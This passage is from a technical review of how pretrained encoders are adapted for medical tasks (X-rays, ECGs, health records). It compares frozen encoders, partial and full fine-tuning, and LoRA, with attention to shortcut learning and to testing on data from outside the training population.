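The usual compromise is to unfreeze the last few layers, on the assumption that early layers detect general patterns such as edges. Khan and Fang (2023), in *Revisiting Fine-tuning Strategies for Self-supervised Medical Imaging Analysis*, found that this was often the wrong choice for encoders pretrained without labels. They used a vision transformer with 12 layers and pretrained it on chest X-rays in two ways:

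- MoCo-v3 is a contrastive method. It trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images.
- MAE is a restorative method. It hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in.

The researchers then trained three layers at a time to recognise diseases in NIH X-rays. Layers 4 to 6 worked best for MoCo-v3, and layers 7 to 9 worked best for MAE. Both choices beat training the last three layers at every amount of target data they tried, from 100 to 75,312 images, and the margin was widest when data were scarce. Training these three middle layers could also beat training all 12.

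The best strategy overall was to discard the last three layers and train the other nine, which improved on ordinary full fine-tuning by up to 5.48%. The last layers may have become too specialised in the pretraining task to be a good starting point for diagnosis. This could explain why retraining only the final layer might lose accuracy, since a final layer on a frozen encoder gets its features from those last layers, even if earlier layers contain more useful ones. All of these strategies trained at least three layers, so the results do not show how large that loss would have been.

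Khan and Fang borrowed surgical fine-tuning, which trains a chosen group of layers, from Lee and colleagues. Lee's group had found that the best layers to train depend on how the target data differ from the source data. When the new images were corrupted, for example by noise or blur, training the first layers worked best. This makes sense if the first layers can undo the corruption, because the later layers then receive the kind of input they learned to handle.

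Training the early layers could help a network adapt to a new scanner if every target image has the same noise. But if the noise is more common among sick patients, training those layers can amplify it as a shortcut.

Training the last few layers can also help or harm, depending on the study. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports two results from 2026 for RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. Chakrapani and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997 by training the last four transformer blocks, but when Nouyed and colleagues trained the last two, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.1%. In the second study, the same change made almost no difference to MedSigLIP (94.4% and 94.8%). These results make it hard to recommend a fixed number of layers to train, even for a single encoder.

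### Small updates throughout the network

Instead of choosing layers, one can let every layer change a little. One method adds a penalty to the training loss for moving the encoder's weights θ away from their pretrained values θ₀. Davila and colleagues tested a version called L²-SP, which minimises

loss + α‖θ − θ₀‖² + β‖w‖²

where w stands for the weights of the final layer. With α = 0, nothing holds the encoder back. As α grows, the result approaches final-layer retraining. On CheXpert, this penalty changed AUROC by less than 0.6 points compared with full fine-tuning in all three networks. On wrist X-rays it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points.

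Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the change instead of its size. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so the layer uses

W + BA

and training changes only B and A. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, B has 768 rows and 4 columns and A has 4 rows and 768 columns, which makes 6,144 trainable weights, or about 1% as many.

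Recent comparisons suggest that such small updates can match full fine-tuning. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) adapted a CT model to outline organs or other structures by training 68,100 weights with LoRA, compared with 62.1 million in full fine-tuning. LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with 10 or 30. Surprisingly, training fewer weights gave no advantage when data were scarcest, but the differences were small.

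In another 2025 study that the review describes, He and colleagues graded diabetic eye disease by training fewer than 500,000 weights around a frozen encoder. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 75.6% for full fine-tuning. They had no test data from an independent source.

Training only a small number of weights can still change the features substantially. LoRA can alter every layer it is applied to, so it could strengthen a faint pacemaker signal enough for the final layer to favour that shortcut, as in the earlier theoretical example. LoRA saves memory and storage, but a hospital worried about shortcuts should test a model adapted this way as it would test a fully fine-tuned one.

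### No consistent ranking in 705 studies

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* is the broadest collection of evidence on these choices. It covers 705 studies published up to August 2026, of which 473 made a controlled comparison, for example by adapting the same pretrained weights in two ways. The review found no consistent ranking of frozen encoders, small updates, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning. Results varied with the task, the amount and kind of data, the methods compared and how researchers tested them.

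They did not average the results, because the studies differed too much. The choice can still matter, even without an overall winner. For example, the same decision made almost no difference for one of Nouyed and colleagues' two encoders but lowered the other's score by nearly 10 points.

The review covers final-layer retraining only in part, because the reviewers did not count it as adaptation and excluded studies that trained only a final layer. A study that compared final-layer retraining with full fine-tuning could still qualify because of the fine-tuning, so this exclusion probably affects the comparisons less than it may seem to. The review also largely leaves out ordinary ImageNet networks, which did not generally count as foundation models. This may matter more, because networks of this kind lost the most from freezing in the work of Wang, Davila and their colleagues.

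The evidence is also limited. Only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) were confirmed to have validated their models on independent outside data, and none met the reviewers' criteria for high evidence strength. Most published advantages of one method over another were therefore measured on data much like the training data, where a shortcut can raise the score.

### A lost shortcut or a lost skill

Suppose a frozen model scores five points lower than a fine-tuned one on ordinary test data. The fine-tuned model may have learned better signs of disease, or it may have learned a shortcut that also works on the test data. The score alone is not enough to tell which. For example, at the first hospital in the invented pacemaker example, suppose the frozen model uses heart size and is right for 75% of patients in every group. One fine-tuned model follows the pacemaker, while another has learned to judge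 the heart better.

| Model | Ordinary test data | Test data with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, uses heart size | 75% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, follows the pacemaker | 80% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned, judges the heart better | 80% | 80% |

Both fine-tuned models beat the frozen one by five points at the hospital. Testing on data with equal numbers of patients in each combination of outcome and attribute distinguishes the two. If the frozen model still does worse than a fine-tuned model on such data, it lacks a skill that the fine-tuned model has. If it does as well or better, at least part of its deficit at the hospital came from not using a shortcut.

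Li and colleagues come close to running this test. In their collapsed-lung data, 74% of patients with the condition had a chest drain, compared with 11% of the others. Using the drain alone as the predictor would give an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers took the quarter of cases with the smallest collapses and separated patients with a drain from those without. The table shows results for four encoders, again with only the final layer trained and then with all layers trained.

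| Encoder | AUROC, all patients | Small collapses detected, drain | Small collapses detected, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 0.958, 0.959 | 97%, 96% | 50%, 72% |
| Ark+ | 0.964, 0.965 | 94%, 92% | 48%, 59% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915, 0.924 | 94%, 94% | 52%, 38% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.871, 0.895 | 87%, 94% | 44%, 38% |

The subgroup measure appears as sensitivity in the paper's text but as AUROC in a table caption. Sensitivity fits the numbers, because every value for patients without a drain corresponds to a whole number of patients in groups of 24, 25, 28, 29 and 32. These groups add up to the 138 such patients in the study.

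All eight frozen encoders missed far more small collapses in patients without a drain than in patients with one, so freezing did not prevent what looks like a strong shortcut. Fine-tuning clearly improved SigLIP2 overall, but among small collapses it helped only for patients with a drain. This would be expected if fine-tuning strengthened the shortcut, in which case the frozen encoder's lower overall score would be partly a benefit. Fine-tuned MedImageInsight gained almost nothing overall but detected many more collapses in patients without a drain, which suggests a real gain in skill that the overall AUROC did not show.

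These interpretations are tentative. The declines for RAD-DINO and SigLIP2 among patients without a drain were inconsistent between folds. The subgroup results also leave out false alarms, and a model can detect more cases simply by calling more patients sick. Detection rates near 50% are as bad as guessing, as the researchers describe them, only if the model also raised false alarms for about half of the healthy patients without a drain. Reporting AUROC among sick and healthy patients without a drain would resolve this.

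Testing on outside data is a useful but less specific way to detect shortcut learning. The review describes a 2026 study by Enda and colleagues, who classified brain tumours from tissue slides with UNI, a pathology encoder. Full fine-tuning and a frozen encoder did about equally well on local slides, but the frozen encoder did better on slides from another collection. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a local shortcut, but feature distortion could produce the same difference without a shortcut.

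Even a balanced test can mislead if fine-tuning both improves the features and strengthens the shortcut, because the two effects can cancel out. To compare the features alone, researchers could freeze the original and fine-tuned encoders and train a new final layer for each on the same balanced data. If the fine-tuned encoder does better on a balanced test, it has probably gained information about the disease. Ye and colleagues made this kind of comparison with bird photographs.

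## Electrocardiograms and health records

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from images. Hospitals also adapt pretrained networks to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, and to health records, which list diagnoses, treatments and test results. Freezing the encoder usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ECGs too. There is much less evidence on whether freezing prevents shortcuts.

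### Predicting heart attacks from ECGs

Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, tried to predict which emergency patients with chest pain would have a heart attack diagnosed within 30 days. They had data on 44,370 such visits to eight hospitals in southern Sweden, and about 5.8% of them led to the diagnosis. They also had 836,972 ECGs from 162,903 other patients. Those ECGs were unsuitable for learning to predict heart attacks in patients with chest pain, but each came with the patient's age and sex. The researchers therefore trained their networks in three stages:

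1. They pretrained the whole network to predict age, sex or both.
2. They replaced the head with a new one, froze everything else, and trained the head to predict heart attacks.
3. They unfroze all the layers and continued training.

This is a form of staged training, which Kumar and colleagues proposed to limit feature distortion. The new head has a hidden layer of 100 units, so it can combine features in more complex ways than a linear final layer can.

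The best of the four networks they tried was fairly small, with about 892,000 parameters. Pretraining on age raised its AUROC from 0.793 to 0.852 on the combined test set. In his thesis, *Predicting adverse cardiac events at the emergency department*, Nyström (2025) reports that the pretrained network reached 0.79 with a tenth of the chest-pain training data, the same score as one without pretraining reached with all of it.

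The study cannot show how much freezing contributed. Nyström and colleagues report AUROC only for the finished networks, and the listed contents of their supplement include no results from the frozen stage. Stopping after the second stage might have worked nearly as well or much worse. Nyström thinks the study's biggest limitation may be that it lacks a comparison with other kinds of transfer learning.

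Part of the test set came from visits after the training period. The best network scored 0.846 on these later visits and 0.857 on the others. Without pretraining, the scores were 0.787 and 0.799, so pretraining raised both scores but left the drop about the same. The later visits covered less than three months at the same hospitals, so this is a mild test of change over time.

### Two checks for shortcuts

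Nyström and colleagues first tested whether heart attacks could be predicted from only the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these details. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, by contrast, the hospital alone was a strong predictor.

This is reassuring, but it tests the data rather than the network. It suggests that recognising the machine would have helped a network little, at least in these eight hospitals. It cannot rule out cues missing from the metadata, such as how staff placed the electrodes. When a patient had no ECG from the first three hours after arrival, the researchers used one from before arrival, so some recordings came from paramedics. If those recordings look different and ambulance patients have more heart attacks,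 a network could learn to use that difference to predict heart attacks.

The second check uses "shortcut" in a different sense, because age and sex are real risk factors. In the test data, 0.8% of visits by patients under 46 led to a heart attack diagnosis, compared with 9.8% for those over 74. The researchers wanted to check whether pretraining had only taught the networks to infer a patient's age and sex, which the hospital already knows, so they fitted a logistic regression on age, sex and each network's prediction. The table gives AUROC without pretraining, then with pretraining on age.

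| Network parameters | ECG prediction alone | ECG prediction with age and sex added |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.768, 0.789 | 0.784, 0.795 |
| 892,000 | 0.793, 0.852 | 0.814, 0.850 |
| 6.8 million | 0.784, 0.837 | 0.806, 0.841 |
| 33 million | 0.723, 0.788 | 0.758, 0.800 |

Pretraining still helped when age and sex were available, so the networks must also have learned something else from it. But the gain for the best network shrank from 0.059 to 0.036, and the gains for the other three shrank by between a third and a half, so some of the original gain probably came from age and sex. Adding these two variables to the best pretrained network did not improve it, as one would expect if its predictions already reflected them.

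Subgroup results also suggest that age and sex do not fully explain the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining improved AUROC among men, among women and in each quarter of the age range, except when the largest network was pretrained to predict sex and tested on the oldest patients. Sex cannot help a network rank patients of the same sex, and age is less useful within a narrow age range.

Neither check shows that the networks ignore other cues. A network could pass both while using age, signs of a heart attack and the position of the electrodes. A more direct test would be to change a suspected cue in the ECG and measure the effect on the prediction.

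The researchers also tried their pretrained encoders on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs from Germany. Pretraining improved all four networks, though the best Swedish network gained only 0.003. Because they fine-tuned these networks on PTB-XL's own diagnoses, the result shows that the encoder is useful elsewhere, but not that the Swedish heart attack model would work in a German hospital.

### A source task that teaches age and sex

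Jabbour and colleagues chose a source task unrelated to the attribute they were worried about. Nyström and colleagues did almost the opposite and trained their encoders to recognise age and sex, which can act as shortcuts in X-rays. Their three larger networks estimated age with an average error of 6.6 to 6.8 years and identified sex correctly in 88–90% of cases.

For heart attacks this may be an advantage, because the risk rises with age in other hospitals too. The same encoder would be risky for a dataset in which the sick patients came from a geriatric ward and the healthy ones from a sports clinic, because age would then predict the disease mainly as a result of how the data were collected. The frozen features would represent age strongly, so even a heavily penalised final layer could use it. Freezing would preserve this problem, but full fine-tuning on the same skewed data would not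 train the network to ignore age either.

### Frozen and fine-tuned ECG encoders

Most comparisons of ECG foundation models keep the encoder frozen. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) explains that a linear layer is easy to train the same way for every model, while the best settings for full fine-tuning differ between models and take a lot of computation to find. Studies that report both methods mostly find full fine-tuning more accurate.

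*Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026) compares frozen encoders with full fine-tuning on a task with two inherited heart conditions and a control group. With frozen encoders, four foundation models had AUROCs between 0.807 and 0.852. Full fine-tuning raised all four, to an average of 0.904. The largest average gain, nearly 0.10, was for arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle.

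Freezing lowers performance much more for some encoders than for others. *ECG-Soup* (2025) compares three pretraining methods on PTB-XL diagnoses. Full fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.924 for the encoder that was weakest when frozen, but only from 0.926 to 0.937 for the strongest, which closed most of the gap between them.

Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, found the same pattern with five encoders. On PTB-XL, their AUROCs ranged from 0.867 to 0.917 when frozen and from 0.923 to 0.931 after full fine-tuning. Other tasks gave more extreme results:

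- Detecting an irregular heart rhythm from a wearable light sensor, a kind of signal absent from pretraining, was impossible with the frozen ECG-JEPA encoder (AUROC 0.477). Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.818.
- Full fine-tuning made almost no difference to xECG, the researchers' own model, when it classified individual heartbeats. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct, went from 0.674 to 0.677.
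- To locate heartbeats during hard exercise, the researchers had only eight patients for training. Full fine-tuning still raised the F1 score of one encoder, ST-MEM, from 0.627 to 0.986.

The last result is another reason not to choose a method by the number of patients alone. Each recording contains many labelled heartbeats, so even eight patients provide many training examples. The task also requires precise timing, which was apparently hard to extract from the frozen features.

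Good frozen features can be enough for routine diagnoses. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) tested eight foundation models and found that, with frozen encoders, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA matched ordinary supervised networks at interpreting adult ECGs. The models also ranked in much the same order whether frozen or fine-tuned. Most did about as well with a linear head as with a non-linear one, but ECG-CPC did consistently worse with a linear head. A linear head may therefore do poorly because it is too simple to use the information the encoder holds.

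Encoders for brain recordings (EEG) seem to depend even more on fine-tuning. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most foundation models beat two task-specific networks after full fine-tuning, but only five ranked above the better of the two when their encoders were frozen.

### Training in Brazil and testing in the United States

Higher accuracy on data like the training data could come from a shortcut, so tests in a different population are more informative. Lunelli and colleagues trained models to predict death using ECGs from a general patient population in Brazil, of whom 4.7% died within five years. They then tested the models on intensive-care patients in the United States, of whom 36% did. The table gives the concordance index, which is the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by who dies first. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance.

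| Encoder | Brazil, frozen | Brazil, all layers | United States, frozen | United States, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.697 | 0.694 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| ECGFounder | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.683 | 0.688 |
| SimDINOv2 transformer | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| xECG | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.703 | 0.710 |

All the models did worse in the United States than in Brazil, and freezing the encoder did not clearly reduce the drop. The average drop was 0.102 with frozen encoders and 0.105 with full fine-tuning. The Brazilian scores may be slightly too high for both methods because they come from the validation data that the researchers used to select the models.

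Full fine-tuning was clearly better than freezing for estimating age in new populations. The researchers again trained on the Brazilian ECGs. Full fine-tuning lowered the average error for all five encoders on both the American ECGs and ECGs from China. On the American ones, the error ranged from 9.3 to 11.6 years with frozen encoders and from 8.2 to 9.9 years with full fine-tuning.

These results differ from those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that full fine-tuning usually did worse than a frozen encoder on photographs from a shifted distribution. One possible reason is that the Brazilian set, with about 346,000 ECGs, is large enough for fine-tuning to improve the features considerably. At least three of the five encoders had also seen Brazilian ECGs during pretraining, so freezing them did not exclude all information specific to Brazil.

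Even if a model transferred well between the two countries, it could still rely on an unwanted cue that exists in both. It could, for example, predict death largely by estimating age. Lunelli and colleagues partly addressed this for xECG by adjusting for age and sex. After adjustment, patients in the quarter with the highest predicted risk still died at 2.1 times the rate of those in the middle half. As in the Swedish study, this shows that the predictions contain information beyond age and sex, but it doesn't identify that information.

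### Health records from different hospitals

Hospitals may record the same thing in different ways, which is a bigger problem for health records than for X-rays. *FoMoH* (2025), a benchmark of foundation models for health records, had to leave one publicly available model out of its test of transfer between hospitals because the units of the model's laboratory measurements were not documented well enough. A frozen encoder trained on blood glucose in one unit will misread values recorded in another.

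In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks on records from 15 intensive-care units in Alberta, Canada, and adapted them to intensive care at a hospital in Boston. Like the Swedish researchers, they first trained a new layer with the rest of the network frozen, then unfroze everything, and did not report separate results for the frozen stage.

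When data from Boston were scarce, the benefit of pretraining in Alberta depended on the outcome. For death within 30 days, the pretrained network had a balanced accuracy of 0.674 with 1% of the Boston training data, compared with 0.664 for the same network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch did better only with 75% or more of the data. For length of stay, in intensive care or in hospital, the pretrained networks beat both the network trained from scratch and a simpler regression model only with 25% or more of the data. For acute kidney injury, they did worse than both with 1% of the data.

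Transfer to a different outcome in the same Alberta units beat models without pretraining in 55 of 56 comparisons, while transfer to Boston did so in 45 of 56. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because 14 of its comparisons used death as both the source and the target task. Even so, transfer seems to have been harder across hospitals than across outcomes.

Differences in treatment may be part of the reason. About 87% of the Alberta patients were on a ventilator, compared with 52% in Boston, and 40% received norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, compared with 11% in Boston. Both treatments were inputs to the networks. Like a chest tube on an X-ray, they reflect doctors' decisions as well as the patient's condition, so they may indicate a different level of risk in each place. A frozen encoder would keep the associations between treatment and risk that it had learned in Alberta.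 Full fine-tuning could correct them, but the network could also learn treatment habits peculiar to Boston.

A frozen encoder can also lack a core feature because its pretraining data never included it. In *Preoperative kidney tumor risk estimation with AI*, Barros, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on more than 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study. They then froze it and trained only the last linear layer on up to 300 patients with kidney tumours, to predict who would be a candidate for further treatment after surgery. The model did not beat the winner of an earlier competition on the same data, which the researchers attribute mainly to the lack of tumour size in the pretraining data.

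Another option is to continue pretraining on local records before training a final layer. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) describes this approach for a Stanford model tested on records from a children's hospital and the Boston intensive-care database. The encoder can adapt to local patients and recording habits without training on the target task's labels, which should make it harder for a skew in those labels to shape the features. But the records often contain diagnoses and treatments, so the encoder may still learn which ones tend to occur together at that hospital.

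The final layer can also introduce a shortcut. *FoMoH* fits a logistic regression to frozen features and chooses its penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly testing it on held-out parts of the training data. Bombari and Mondelli's result implies that a penalty chosen for local accuracy can still leave the model relying on spurious features.

### A missing comparison

None of these studies measures reliance on a shortcut first with the encoder frozen and then with all layers trained. The Swedish data would be well suited to such a test. Judging by the published percentages, the training set contains about 950 visits by men who had a heart attack and 11,500 by women who did not. Training only on these visits would make sex match the outcome perfectly, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but with about 15 times as many cases of disease. Researchers could then compare frozen and fine-tuned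 networks on test patients whose sex was unrelated to the outcome. Repeating the test with one encoder pretrained to predict sex and another pretrained to predict age would show how much the source task matters.
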